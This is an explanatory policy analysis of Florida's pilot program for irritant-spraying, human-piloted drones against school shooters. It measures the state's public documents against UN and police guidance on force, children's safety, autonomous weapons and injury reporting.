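The guidance advises police to take particular care with people whom a weapon is more likely to harm, including children. It treats hand-held irritants as a response to an imminent threat of injury, and warns against using irritants in closed spaces without enough ventilation or a way out. A pilot who sprayed a gunman in the act of shooting would be responding to an imminent threat, but doing so in a locked classroom could go against the warning about closed spaces, although gel spreads less than gas. The guidance also advises aiming impact projectiles at the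 lower abdomen or legs, and the same concern about hitting the head applies to ramming drones.

In a 2016 UN report on policing assemblies, the special rapporteurs Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai recommended banning autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and using remotely controlled force only with the greatest caution. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force at an assembly. The rapporteurs' warning about remote force would apply to Mithril's piloted drones, but neither ban would. A future drone that chose and sprayed pupils by itself would be much harder to defend.

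Without the contracts, the best available comparison is with the company's funding request and the state's announcement.

| Safeguard in the 2020 guidance | Florida's two public documents |
|---|---|
| Independent testing before use | No such test; the request pays business-development teams to assess the pilot |
| Particular care for children | No rule on a pupil's age, size or health |
| Limits on irritants in closed spaces | No rule on where pilots may spray |
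| Prompt medical help | No plan for washing or treating pupils |
| Reporting and investigation of injuries | General measures of safety, but no duty to report each injury |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a budget form is not meant to contain detailed rules on force. The contracts or the company's manuals may contain some of them. But parents cannot check the rules unless they are published, and the second request for public money was an opportunity to publish them.

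The form asked what penalties the state might impose if the company failed to deliver. The company answered "financial penalties", but gave no amount and did not list the failures that would trigger them. LaGrone reported that as of August the state had not named the three new districts. The state could therefore still make their share of the $564,500 conditional on published rules on the use of force, independent testing and a report on every injury.
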